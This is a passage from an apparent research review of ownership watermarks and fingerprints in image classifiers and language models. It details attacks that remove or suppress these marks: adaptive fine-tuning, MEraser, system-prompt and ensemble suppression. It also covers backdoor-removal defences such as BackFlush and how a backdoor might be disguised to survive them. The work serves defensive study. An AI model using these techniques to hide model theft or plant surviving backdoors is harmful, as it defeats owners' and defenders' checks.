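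| Lu and colleagues | 1,000 labelled pictures | Below the threshold | 0.7–7.9 points |

The 20% in the first row, for abstract images, is twice the chance level, although Shafieinejad and colleagues describe the marks as fully removed. The 16% in the second row is for unrelated images, where chance is a poor guide. Aiken and colleagues found that an unmarked network could assign the "secret" class to more than half of these images at some points in its training. A moderately high match on such images is therefore weak evidence that a network is marked, even if nobody has attacked the mark.

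A thief may also know how the owner makes trigger pictures without having seen the actual ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) designed adaptive attacks for this case, meaning attacks that use knowledge of the scheme. They applied eleven schemes to five datasets, which gave 55 marked models, and assumed the thief had half of each test set and some pictures from other datasets.

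The thief trains an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, to produce imitations of the owner's trigger images that the stolen model assigns to a chosen class. The thief then gives these imitations random labels from other classes and fine-tunes the model on them. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning left trigger success at 99% for both a noise watermark and one that used unrelated images. Fine-tuning on imitations cut it to 4% for the noise watermark and 17% for the unrelated images. The method depends on good imitations, and the autoencoder copied content watermarks badly. On a traffic-sign dataset, fine-tuning on imitations left trigger success at 54%, compared with 0.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

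Lee and colleagues conclude that their adaptive attacks broke all eleven schemes, but by a lenient standard, which counts a scheme as broken if trigger success falls below 80% on at least one dataset without a large loss of accuracy. In a ten-class task, matching 79 of 100 random labels would still be overwhelming evidence of copying, since an unmarked model would match about ten. When they lowered the threshold to 10%, the adaptive version of the replacement attack defeated the watermarks in 18 of the 55 models. The evidence that a capable thief can remove these marks is strong, but it comes more from studies that used a chance-level threshold than from Lee and colleagues' count of broken schemes.

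### How owners made marks harder to remove

Early watermarks were easy to separate from the rest of the network because a model can store a few memorised pictures in neurons that it uses for little else. Jia, Choquette-Choo and Papernot tried to make this separation harder in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2021). They placed a small square on pictures from one class, labelled them as another class, and added a term to the training loss that rewards the network for mixing its internal representations of marked and ordinary pictures, so that pictures in each group lie closer, on average, to those in the other group than to those in their own.

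If a watermark shares neurons with the task, deleting those neurons also removes features that the task needs. In the designers' own pruning test, trigger success fell below 20% only after accuracy had dropped by more than 40 points. Sharing neurons also helps the watermark survive when a thief copies the model through queries, because the copy may learn the watermark along with the ordinary features.

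Independent tests partly support this. In the comparison by Lukas and colleagues, the entangled mark was the only one on ImageNet to survive every attack that modified the stolen network. It also survived when a thief trained a new network of the same design on the marked model's outputs, but it did not survive transfer learning. They attribute this to the mark being in low-level features, such as edges and textures, which a pre-trained network already has and doesn't relearn from the marked model. Removing the entangled mark lowered the accuracy of the thief's model on ImageNet by three points, compared with at most two for the other schemes.

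Entanglement has drawbacks for the owner too. When Lee and colleagues used the designers' code, the CIFAR-10 model responded to only 16% of its triggers before anyone attacked it, which they considered too low to prove ownership. Lu and colleagues started from a CIFAR-10 model that responded to all its triggers, so the outcome evidently depends on the set-up. Lukas and colleagues noticed that a model can lose the ability to recognize a whole class while it learns a content or entangled mark. This is hard to see in average accuracy, because losing one of ImageNet's thousand classes lowers it by only about 0.1%.

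In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023), Gan and colleagues found that many networks without the watermark lie close to the watermarked one in weight space, so small changes to the weights are enough to remove it. This helps explain why removal often reduces accuracy so little. To counter this, they search during training for nearby weights at which the watermark fails, and train the network so that the watermark works there too.

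*Class-Feature Watermark* (2026) builds an artificial class out of pictures from outside the task, so the watermark behaves more like a category that the network has learned. Most watermarks rely instead on individual pictures that the network memorises as exceptions, and an attacker can look for the boundary between those exceptions and ordinary pictures. The new watermark is meant to survive both copying of the model through queries and a later attempt to remove the watermark from the copy.

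Owners can also interfere with a particular attack by adding a decoy. Lu and colleagues tested this against their own method. The owner's real mark used many secret classes, and the decoy was a set of 200 trigger pictures that shared one class. The attack misidentified the mark as single-class, cleaned the wrong class, and left the real mark almost intact. The decoy lowered the model's accuracy by about 3% on average. But a thief who suspected a decoy could treat every mark as if it used many classes. Lu and colleagues found that this approach still removed two single-class marks on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy by less than three extra points.

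None of these designs settles whether ownership watermarks can survive attacks. Attacks defeated the older designs within a few years, and there has been less time to attack the newer ones. The section on proofs discusses whether any watermark can be guaranteed to survive.

### What standard defences remove by accident

Routine defenders would have no reason to run the attacks above that use copying, imitations or a purpose-built repair, so those attacks are little guide to whether a watermark survives routine defenses. The relevant experiments use ordinary fine-tuning, pruning, Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, and they suggest that survival depends largely on the kind of trigger.

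Aiken and colleagues could not simply reuse existing backdoor defences because, they write, unmodified Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning leave unrelated-image marks "largely untouched". An unrelated image contains no small patch for Neural Cleanse to reconstruct. It also has no correct label for the retraining step, because a handwritten digit, for example, fits none of the classes of a model that recognises aeroplanes and frogs. Even if the defender reconstructs a pattern, the secret class may not stand out. On CIFAR-10, the patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered for noise and unrelated-image marks did little to help its outlier test identify that class. Content marks are more vulnerable because each is a fixed patch that leads to one class.

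The passage in Aiken and colleagues gives reasons rather than measurements. Lu and colleagues supply some figures from CIFAR-10, with 1,000 labelled pictures. They report trigger success on a scale that makes different schemes comparable:

score = 50 + 50 × (x − θ) / (1 − θ)

Here x is the trigger success rate and θ is the threshold for that scheme, both as fractions. A score of 100 means every trigger still works, and a score below 50 means the owner can no longer prove ownership. The table gives the score after each treatment, with clean accuracy in brackets. All five models started with a score of 100 and clean accuracy of about 94%.

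| Kind of mark | Fine-Pruning | Laundering (Aiken and colleagues' attack) | Neural Dehydration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 44.7 (86.4%) | 48.1 (91.1%) | 45.8 (93.1%) |
| Noise | 67.0 (87.4%) | 77.4 (90.7%) | 5.7 (93.1%) |
| Unrelated images | 52.6 (85.9%) | 100.0 (88.8%) | 44.9 (92.7%) |
| Abstract images | 59.8 (85.4%) | 69.7 (87.0%) | 49.3 (86.0%) |
| Entangled | 70.2 (88.9%) | 70.2 (91.1%) | 47.6 (93.3%) |

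Fine-Pruning removed only the content mark out of the five, but it greatly weakened the unrelated-image mark. Lukas and colleagues measured a threshold of 15% for this kind of mark on CIFAR-10, so a score of 52.6 means that only about 19% of the trigger pictures still worked. The same threshold applies to abstract images, where a score of 59.8 means that about 32 of the hundred pictures kept their secret labels. An owner could still make a case with 32 matches, but a much weaker one than before.

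The claim about Neural Cleanse is better supported. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues kept their own removal procedure but recovered the triggers with an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. The content mark fell to 47.5, while the abstract-image mark stayed at 93.0 and the entangled mark at 98.4. The recovered patterns looked similar regardless of which mark the network carried, which suggests that they reflected general weaknesses of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

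The table includes conflicting results on laundering. Aiken and colleagues report that it cut trigger success for unrelated images to 16%, but in Lu and colleagues' reproduction every trigger still worked. The two teams used different networks, and the method has several settings to tune. An experiment on one network is therefore weak evidence of whether a given defence will remove a given watermark.

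Lukas and colleagues likewise report that Neural Cleanse often weakened watermarks without removing them, but they cite the laundering paper for this, so they may mean that attack instead. Their design also favours the remover, because it assumes that both sides know the results of every combination of settings and choose the best settings for themselves. Someone running a routine defence has no trigger images to test against and doesn't tune the defence to defeat a watermark, so accidental removal should be less common than their results suggest.

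Fine-tuning is the most common change people make to a downloaded model, and its effect on a watermark depends heavily on how it is done. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning left unrelated-image marks above 92% on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, it left noise marks at 99% but cut abstract-image marks to 60% and content marks to 25%. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned with a large learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more. This pushed the unrelated-image mark below the threshold but also cut the model's accuracy from 93.7% to 84.6%. Pruning, which developers use to shrink a model, had a milder effect. When Lee and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in the final layers, only 7 of the 55 marked models fell below 80% trigger success.

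Accuracy matters here because routine defenders watch it. Fine-Pruning with 1,000 pictures lowered accuracy by 5 to 24 points across the ten schemes Lu and colleagues tested. A thief with no alternative might accept that loss, but a company that wants a working product would probably collect more data or choose a gentler setting, and either choice could change what happens to the watermark. *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) describes an extreme case where two backdoor defences ruined the model before they removed its watermark. A defender who checked accuracy would discard the ruined model, so the watermark would survive in any model people used.

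Accidental damage may also be reversible. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) found that watermarks that had faded during fine-tuning could be restored by further training on the original training data, without the trigger pictures, as long as fine-tuning had not moved the weights too far. In such cases, fine-tuning had suppressed the link between trigger and payload without erasing it. An owner needs the fine-tuned weights to restore the watermark, and a company that sells answers through an interface would not normally provide them.

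## Whether ownership watermarks survive in language models

The owner of a language model often has to look for a watermark through somebody else's chat interface. The company that hosts the model can change its replies without touching the weights, by putting its own instructions in front of every question, refusing odd questions, editing the replies or combining several models. The watermark can therefore disappear from the replies while it is still in the weights.

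Studies of watermark removal usually report the evasion rate, the share of queries that no longer verify ownership. Some call this the attack success rate, a term that means something different in backdoor research. An owner can sometimes still prove ownership when the evasion rate is high. If two correct replies out of ten are enough proof, for example, the watermark survives an evasion rate of 80%.

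### How four schemes plant and check a mark

Instructional Fingerprinting trains a model to respond to each of ten secret keys with the Japanese word for hedgehog. It has several versions. In the simplest, the owner trains all the model's weights on the keys, along with five ordinary instructions per key to preserve normal behaviour. A chat version puts each key inside a request to decrypt a message and trains the model only on the reply, not on the key's random text. In both versions, the owner tests a model by sending it the keys and checking for the word.

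The adapter version trains only the table that converts tokens into numbers and a small added component, the adapter, which the owner keeps private. To check a suspect model, the owner combines the suspect model's table with the private adapter and the rest of the original model. A thief's changes to the other weights therefore don't affect the check, but the owner needs access to the suspect model's weights.

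Chain & Hash deals with false claims. An owner who could choose the secret replies freely might choose ones that a rival's model already gives. The scheme therefore calculates each reply from the questions:

reply number for question q = H(q, all the questions, all the possible replies) mod 256

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns text into a number that nobody can control, and "mod 256" reduces that number to a position in a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure". The owner trains the model to give the secret replies to ten questions and needs two correct replies to claim ownership. According to *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, an unmarked model gives a particular secret reply less than once in a thousand tries, so it would pass this test by chance about 4.5 times in 100,000.

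That protects against accidental matches better than against cheating. At that rate, a false claimant with a copy of a rival's model would need to try about 22,000 sets of questions, on average, to find one that passes. Publishing a dated commitment to the questions before the model appears, as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues, would prevent this kind of search.

In *ImF*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) try to make both the question and the reply look ordinary. Their scheme, Implicit Fingerprint, encodes the owner's identity as a string of bits and hides it in a sentence. To choose each word of the sentence, the software sorts the likely next words into groups of similar total probability, and the next bits decide which group to use. A language model then writes a question that the sentence answers, and revises the question until the unmarked model no longer replies with that sentence.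 In one example, the question asks for a ten-word summary of scientific journals' discussions, and the secret reply is a plausible summary.

Perinucleus, the method in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, also uses natural questions, but takes the reply from the model's own second-rank choices:

1. Rank the possible next tokens after the question by how probable the model finds them.
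2. Set aside the top tokens that together hold 80% of the probability.
3. Pick one of the next three at random as the secret reply.

The replies are sensible but uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4% before training. Because they are already plausible outputs, training has to change the model less than it would for random words. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model could therefore hold 24,576 marks without a significant drop in benchmark scores. Earlier designs that paired natural questions with random replies noticeably damaged the model after 256 marks.

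### Survival under ordinary use

Most people who download a model fine-tune it, and the evidence on whether marks survive this is mixed. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, found that further fine-tuning removed none of the three schemes they tested. Other results vary more:

| Mark | Who tested it | Trigger success after fine-tuning |
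|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, simplest version | Its designers | 32–44% in ten models, 78% in another |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, chat version | Its designers | 100% in 11 of 12 cases, 75% in the other |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, adapter version | Its designers | 100% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Wu and colleagues | 100% in 14 of 15 models, 70% in the other |
| Chain & Hash | Wu and colleagues | 10–100% |
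| Implicit Fingerprint | Its designers | 70–100% |
| Perinucleus, 1,024 marks | Its designers | 77% |
| Perinucleus, 8,192 marks | Its designers | Over 60% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and Implicit Fingerprint | Fu and colleagues | 100% |

The results conflict most sharply for Chain & Hash. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning cut its trigger success to 10% or 20% in three Qwen models, while Fu and colleagues found no loss. Five researchers worked on both papers, so the conflict is more likely due to different training settings than to differences between laboratories. Wu and colleagues used a large learning rate, and large learning rates also did more damage to watermarks in image classifiers. Even so, only two of their fifteen models gave fewer than the two correct replies that Chain & Hash requires.

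The scheme's designers measured how many queries an owner would need for a 99% chance of getting two different correct replies. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on general instructions, medical conversations or both, and tested them under several system prompts, which are the instructions a host puts before every conversation. The worst case needed 270 queries, and the others needed 35 or fewer. Storing the weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, barely affected the mark.

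A system prompt alone can hide an owner's mark, so a company that gives its chatbot a personality could do this without knowing that the mark exists. *Hey, That's My Model!* reports that telling a model to answer like a pirate made Chain & Hash fail completely unless its training had included varied system prompts. With that training, random-token questions revealed the mark more than 99% of the time and natural questions 83% on average. The same kind of instruction cut the success rate of Perinucleus from 100% to below 10%. A setting in Perinucleus's published code restored the rate to about 90%, but the model then followed ordinary system prompts less reliably.

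Merging has erratic effects on watermarks. Wu and colleagues averaged each marked model with its unmarked counterpart in equal parts. Across three schemes and fifteen models, 34 of the 45 marked models kept all ten marks, ten lost all of them, and one kept eight. The marks within a model evidently don't survive or fail independently. Fu and colleagues found that merging removed an Implicit Fingerprint from one Qwen model at equal weights, but not at other ratios.

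These were also mild tests of merging. Arora and colleagues found that merging weakened backdoors much more when they averaged more models, so watermarks that survive a merge of two models might not survive a merge of more.

Li and colleagues tested a wider range of benign planted behaviours in *Backdoor4Good*. They trained four models to respond to a special token in the system prompt by refusing harmful requests, adopting a style, unlocking restricted answers or stating an identity, using 200 triggered and 200 ordinary examples for each behaviour. They report that the behaviours appeared in 97% of triggered cases on average, although the individual results in their table average 98.5%. All four models stated the planted identity every time the token appeared. The behaviours mostly survived further training on general instructions but weakened after training on code, which is less like the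 data used to plant them.

When a behaviour weakened, the model usually stopped responding to the trigger and didn't start misbehaving. That is convenient for someone who fine-tunes the model, but an owner would get no warning that the watermark had gone. The trigger's place in the system prompt also limits its use as evidence, because a thief who hosts the model controls that prompt and may not let the owner change it.

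### Erasing marks from the weights

*MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a blind backdoor defence to remove ownership marks. The original defence, SEAM, retrains a model on random data until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then restores the task with clean data. Language models recover poorly from this drastic forgetting, so MEraser uses a milder form. It trains the model on questions paired with unrelated answers, which weakens memorised links, then repairs the model with ordinary examples.

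The method used 900 training examples in total and none of the secret questions or replies. It cut trigger success from 100% to 0% for Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and a scheme based on rarely trained tokens in all three 7-billion-parameter models tested.

The repair was incomplete for Instructional Fingerprinting. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In a Llama 2 model, perplexity rose from 4.8 before removal to 7.3 after the repair, and the other two models showed similar increases. For the other schemes, perplexity was lower after the repair than before removal.

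When Fu and colleagues repeated the test, MEraser achieved evasion rates of 90% to 100%, but it needed different training settings for each scheme. This is an obstacle for a thief, who cannot check whether a watermark is gone without knowing its trigger. The thief could train the model for longer than necessary, but would risk damaging it.

MEraser, which attacks memorised links whether or not they are harmful, removed the Chain & Hash mark completely. A defender who used a similar method against a suspected backdoor would probably remove such a mark too, even without intending to, unless the method had some way to spare it, as BackFlush is meant to have. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* argues that conventional backdoor detectors will miss its mark because the mark is benign, which is plausible for tools that look for harmful replies.

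### Keeping marks out of the replies

A host can also try to suppress a watermark without changing the model's weights. Wu and colleagues wrote a system prompt that tells the model to look for signs of an ownership query and to reason towards a normal answer. The prompt completely suppressed Instructional Fingerprinting in all fifteen models, largely because that scheme's queries contain the word "FINGERPRINT". When the owner had planted the watermark by training all the weights, Chain & Hash still worked at least 80% of the time despite the prompt, and Implicit Fingerprint worked every time.

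Marks planted through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, were less reliable. Under the same system prompt, Chain & Hash marks planted this way worked no more than half the time in 14 of the 15 models, though some had worked poorly from the start. Using LoRA takes less compute but can make the mark easier to suppress.

Fu and colleagues suppressed marks by running three models together, each with a different owner's mark. One method favours next tokens that more than one model ranks as likely. A secret reply usually comes from only one model, so this method tends to avoid it. It suppressed every mark from all three schemes. The other method uses each model to rate the others' complete replies and picks the most natural one. It suppressed 98% of Instructional Fingerprinting marks, 100% of Chain & Hash marks and 78% of Implicit Fingerprint marks on average. The figure for Implicit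 Fingerprint may be lower because its replies are designed to look normal.

Like merging and distillation, both methods rely on other models that lack the planted behaviour. Running three models costs more than running one, but some companies do it to get better answers. Fu and colleagues also tested an ordinary method of combining models, with no step aimed at ownership marks. It suppressed every mark in some cases and between none and half in others, so a host could also hide a mark by accident.

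Nasery and colleagues carried out the broadest test of deliberate evasion. They assumed a host who has the weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret questions and has no other model of equal quality. Their adaptive attacks defeated most of the ten schemes they tried, usually with a loss of less than 10% on ordinary benchmarks. The defeated schemes included Perinucleus, whose development Nasery also led.

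| Scheme | Kind of mark | Weaknesses | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Scrambled key with a fixed reply | Exact matching, overconfidence, unnatural queries, leaked statistics | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | Rare question with a reply chosen by hash | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | Natural question with a reply that hides bits | Exact matching, overconfidence | 100% |
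| Perinucleus | Natural question with an uncommon next word | Exact matching, overconfidence, leaked statistics | 100% |
| MergePrint | Optimised string with a trained reply | Exact matching, overconfidence, unnatural queries | 100% |
| FPEdit | Short phrase pairs edited into the weights | Exact matching | 100% |
| EditMF | Invented facts about novels edited into the weights | Exact matching | 94% |
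| RoFL | String found by search, with nothing planted | Unnatural queries | 100% |
| ProFLingo | String found by search, with nothing planted | Unnatural queries | 100% |
| DSWatermark | Biased word choice on chosen topics | Leaked statistics | 65% |

The weaknesses work as follows:

- Exact matching: the owner looks for particular words, so a small change to the reply can make the check fail.
- Overconfidence: the model is far more certain of a memorised reply than of an ordinary one, so a host can recognise the reply without knowing the question.
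- Unnatural queries: strings of mixed scripts or random tokens stand out from what real users type, so a host can refuse them.
- Leaked statistics: replies that share words or patterns affect the model's other output, where a host can detect and counteract them.

RoFL and ProFLingo are intrinsic fingerprints, which identify a model without changing its weights. But if the owner's queries look strange, filters such as ONION, which are meant to block backdoor triggers, could block them too.

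### Why durable marks are easy to notice

Attackers who plant backdoors and owners who plant watermarks both want the trigger to work every time, so they train the model until it gives one reply to the trigger with near certainty. Such certainty is unusual because the answer to an ordinary question can rarely be worded in only one way. Yang and colleagues used a similar overconfidence to find backdoors in image classifiers, so overconfidence can reveal a watermark as well as a backdoor.

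Training the mark less preserves more of the model's performance but makes the mark less likely to survive. Nasery and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning is more likely to erase less confident marks. In the Perinucleus experiments, 97% of 1,024 marks survived fine-tuning when the owner trained them without restraint, and the model's average benchmark score was 58.0. When the owner also held the model close to its original behaviour, the score was 61.1, but 77% of the marks survived. Adding more marks under the same restraint lowered their average confidence, and a smaller share survived.

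FPEdit and EditMF partly avoid overconfidence because they edit facts into the weights instead of fine-tuning the model on repeated examples. Nasery and colleagues found that the two methods' replies were harder to single out, and that suppressing FPEdit reduced the model's ordinary performance more, by about 10%.

### How designers can respond

Accepting a match anywhere in the reply, or asking the same question in several ways, helps an owner against some attacks. Nasery and colleagues report that looser matching still left evasion rates of 95% for Chain & Hash and about 90% for FPEdit. For EditMF in a Llama model, the rate was about 70% when the owner asked each question in four ways and needed only one correct answer. Instructional Fingerprinting, Perinucleus and Implicit Fingerprint still failed completely.

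Removing 95% of the marks may not be enough to hide a theft. The Chain & Hash test used 128 marks, so about six would still verify. If an unmarked model gives each secret reply once in a thousand tries, the chance of six or more matches is about one in 200 million. Looser matching makes accidental matches more common, so an owner would need to measure their rate again, but six matches could still be strong evidence.

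The same applies to DSWatermark, the scheme that biases word choice. After the attack, about 35 of 100 replies still passed a statistical test that about 1 in 100 unmarked texts should pass. An owner who combined many replies would still have a strong case if the replies were reasonably independent. The scheme's weakness is that the bias leaked into close to 35% of texts generated from unrelated prompts, which gave the host examples to learn the pattern from.

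Natural questions avoid filters that look for strange text and can reduce false alarms. Wu and colleagues found that published models with Instructional Fingerprinting sometimes gave the hedgehog reply to fragments containing only two Japanese characters, and once to a normal question about investigating human rights abuses. These accidental replies could reveal the mark to a thief and weaken it as evidence. But natural questions are closer to the data people use for fine-tuning, so if their replies are arbitrary, fine-tuning may erase them sooner. Perinucleus reduces this problem by choosing replies to which the model already assigns a reasonable probability.

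Planting many marks gives the owner more evidence and some spares. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* assumes that each question becomes useless once the owner has asked it, because a host could learn to block it. It also bounds the risk of a false claim. If an owner claims a model when more than m of M replies match, and picks each reply at random from k candidates, then:

probability of a false claim ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

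With ten marks, k = 3 and a threshold of five matches, the bound is 0.57, which is too high to serve as proof. With 1,024 marks and a threshold of 512, it is about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. The threshold is half the marks in both cases, but the larger number makes a coincidence practically impossible. Using more marks helps when fine-tuning erases some of them, but not when an attack suppresses all of them.

Many marks can also help an owner who gives each customer a differently marked copy. To hide the marks, customers could pool their copies and reject any answer on which the copies disagree. The proposed defence gives each mark to a random subset of copies, so that all the pooled copies share some marks. In simulations with 2,048 copies, about 500 marks per copy and three colluding customers, the owner identified at least one of the three almost every time. The number of marks needed grows steeply with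 the size of the group, though running more models also costs the group more.

This defence assumes that when all the models in a group agree on an answer, the group must give that answer. It doesn't protect against the combinations Fu and colleagues tested, because the other models in them came from different owners and had never learned the watermark.

Nearly all these experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Nasery and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. More recent research covers larger models. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), for example, uses 19 models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

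## Removing a backdoor while keeping a watermark

A company that cleans a downloaded model would ideally remove any backdoor and leave the owner's watermark working. Most experiments only remove a backdoor or only attack a watermark. Rachapudi and colleagues ran the most direct test of both together. They took language models that carried a watermark and malicious backdoors, cleaned them with seven existing defences and two versions of their own method, BackFlush, and checked whether the watermark could still be verified.

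### How BackFlush works

BackFlush relies on an effect similar to the one behind Locphylax: if a defender trains something new into a backdoored model and then removes it, the old backdoor tends to disappear too. Locphylax plants made-up triggers for this purpose, whereas BackFlush uses ordinary questions and answers. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload. The cleaning has three steps:

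1. Train the suspect model on a set of ordinary examples together with an auxiliary set that it hasn't yet learned. The experiments used general-knowledge questions as the ordinary set and science questions as the auxiliary set.
2. Record h_initial, the model's average internal representation of the auxiliary examples at its last layer.
3. Make the model unlearn the auxiliary set while it continues to train on the ordinary one.

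For the third step, the team first tried gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the auxiliary set:

minimise: error on ordinary examples − error on auxiliary examples

The error on a correct answer is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives that answer. This error is about 4.6 when p is 1% and 13.8 when p is one in a million, and it has no upper limit. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase the error, so it can always go further by making the model worse, and the damage can spread to unrelated behaviour. It removed the backdoors, but the watermark could no longer be verified.

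The second version rotates the representation h of the auxiliary examples instead:

minimise: error on ordinary examples + 1 − cos(h, −h_initial)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The rotation term therefore starts at 2 and falls to its minimum of 0 when h points opposite to its starting direction. In the reported run, this took about 100 batches. Rachapudi and colleagues argue that the bounded term keeps the updates small enough to preserve the watermark. However, the bound limits the loss, not how far the weights move, so it is a reason to expect less damage but not a guarantee.

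### How the defences compared

The table gives the range across three models. Perplexity is for short stories, and lower is better.

| Defence | Trigger success rate | Perplexity | Watermark verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99% | 5.5–5.8 | Yes |
| Fine-Mixing | 27–35% | 10.3–16.1 | No |
| Merging | 20–27% | 13.1–15.2 | No |
| Information Conflicts | 36–50% | 8.4–11.2 | No |
| Distillation from a clean teacher | 44–60% | 10.2–11.6 | No |
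| SANDE | 47–57% | 9.2–13.1 | No |
| BEEAR | 30–33% | 10.0–11.3 | Yes |
| Locphylax | 13–27% | 8.7–10.6 | Yes |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.4–2.3% | 9.2–11.4 | No |
| BackFlush, rotation | 0.7–1.0% | 6.1–7.3 | Yes |

Only the rotation version both removed nearly all the backdoors and kept the watermark. It also did the least damage to ordinary text prediction, and clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the untreated model's. It worked about equally well on triggers made of typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns.

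Four of the five older defences that destroyed the watermark make the suspect model more like other models, which weakens any watermark those models lack. The fifth, SANDE, searches for an input that makes the model produce a payload the defender has guessed, then trains the model not to respond to that input.

BEEAR's result is unsurprising because it targets harmful answers. Locphylax is harder to explain because it doesn't depend on whether the payload is harmful.

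### Problems with the evidence

Rachapudi and colleagues don't name the watermark they used. In their introduction, they describe watermarks as triggers with licensing messages as payloads, but the specific schemes they review elsewhere put statistical patterns into text. If the watermark was statistical, its survival is weak evidence that trigger-based marks would survive.

They also report survival only as true or false. Some schemes still verify ownership after most of their triggers have stopped working, so a badly weakened watermark could count as preserved. An owner would want to know how many triggers still worked and whether those would survive the next round of fine-tuning.

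Parts of the paper contradict each other. Its tick-and-cross chart marks BEEAR and Locphylax as failing to preserve watermarks, but its results table shows that both did in all three models. The experiment description lists Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion parameters, while the results table lists versions with 8 billion and 7 billion. The text gives a trigger success rate of about 25% for Information Conflicts, compared with 36% to 50% in the table.

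The older defences may look worse in this comparison than they are. Lin and colleagues reported that Locphylax left trigger success at 3% to 6%, against 13% to 27% here. The backdoors differed, so both results could be right, but designers may not tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The comparison also omits results for training on the ordinary examples alone, which is part of both BackFlush stages. This training probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since fine-tuning on clean data was much less effective in Lin and colleagues' tests.

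BackFlush's result is promising, but it covers only one watermark, which is not identified. It needs to be repeated independently with a named watermarking scheme and a count of how many triggers survive.

### The detection test

BackFlush only cleans a model that fails a detection test. The defender trains the suspect model and a clean baseline model on the same made-up backdoor, and compares their losses at the start. The test flags the suspect model if

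loss of the baseline − loss of the suspect > τ

where τ is a chosen threshold. The idea is that a model that already links a trigger to an odd reply will learn another such link more easily. Rachapudi and colleagues planted nine backdoors in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and then added a tenth. Its loss started well below that of a clean model learning the same trigger, and the two converged within 20 training steps. The initial gap was about the same when the model started with only one backdoor. The test is also quick because the defender doesn't have to try every word in the vocabulary.

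BackFlush's test needs a clean baseline, even though the paper presents BackFlush as a defence that doesn't rely on clean models. A bigger problem for model owners is that the paper never tests a model that carries only a watermark. One existing backdoor was enough to produce the gap that the test measures, and a trigger-based watermark works the same way as a backdoor, so a legitimate watermarked model might fail.

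This might not happen if the baseline carries the same watermark, because the watermark's effect should then largely cancel out. Rachapudi and colleagues assume that every owner marks a model when creating it, so a defender could use the original release as the baseline for a modified version. Even a false alarm would do little harm if the cleaning that follows preserves the watermark.

### Why blind removal might spare a mark

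Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied when removing one planted behaviour also removes others. They worked with six models from three families, each with eight behaviours triggered by different sets of three unusual words. Two triggers switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed the letter case, and two produced the sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". The team trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and tested the remaining seven.

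In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also disabled the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not disable it. In all the models, by contrast, the two fixed sentences mostly survived the removal of other kinds of behaviour, although removing the sentences weakened some of those behaviours.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every component of the network. They then compared the changes made by two removals, i and j:

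distance(i, j) = sum over components of |change made by i − change made by j|

Removing one behaviour disabled another only when it changed the network in nearly the same way as removing the other behaviour directly. As the distance between these two changes shrank, the success rate of the other behaviour's trigger stayed high until a threshold and then dropped sharply. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining trigger success was 0.88 to 0.95, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. However, all the triggers had the same three-word form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that form, and the effect could be weaker for more varied triggers.

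"MY NAME IS BOB" has the same form as many ownership replies, so the result suggests that some kinds of blind removal could leave a watermark intact. For the same reason, they could also leave intact a backdoor with a fixed reply.

A fixed reply can't fully explain the BackFlush result, because BackFlush also removed some malicious payloads that were fixed sentences, such as a false headline about a chief executive resigning. Timing may have mattered, since the set-up assumes that the owner adds the watermark before the attacker adds the backdoors. Adi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added a second set of trigger pictures to a marked image classifier. Fine-tuning removed most of the second set and left the first intact.

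Planting a behaviour earlier doesn't always protect it when a later one is removed. Bouger and colleagues also tested Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted language-switching triggers during the original training. Removing a lowercase trigger that the team had added later weakened the language-switching triggers too.

### The disguised backdoor

A method that separates watermarks from backdoors without the owner's key must rely on some property of the behaviour, such as when someone planted it, how strongly they trained it, or what form the reply takes. An attacker who learns which property matters can try to build it into a backdoor. If the attempt works, selective removal would leave the backdoor in place along with the watermark. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk, noting that their results could help attackers design backdoors that survive the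 removal of others.

An attacker can't copy every property of a watermark. Someone who tampers with a model after its release can't plant a backdoor before the owner plants the watermark. A backdoor also has to be useful to the attacker, so a defence that targets harmful behaviour can remove it and leave a harmless statement of ownership in place. BEEAR's results are consistent with this, although it left about 30% of the backdoor triggers working.

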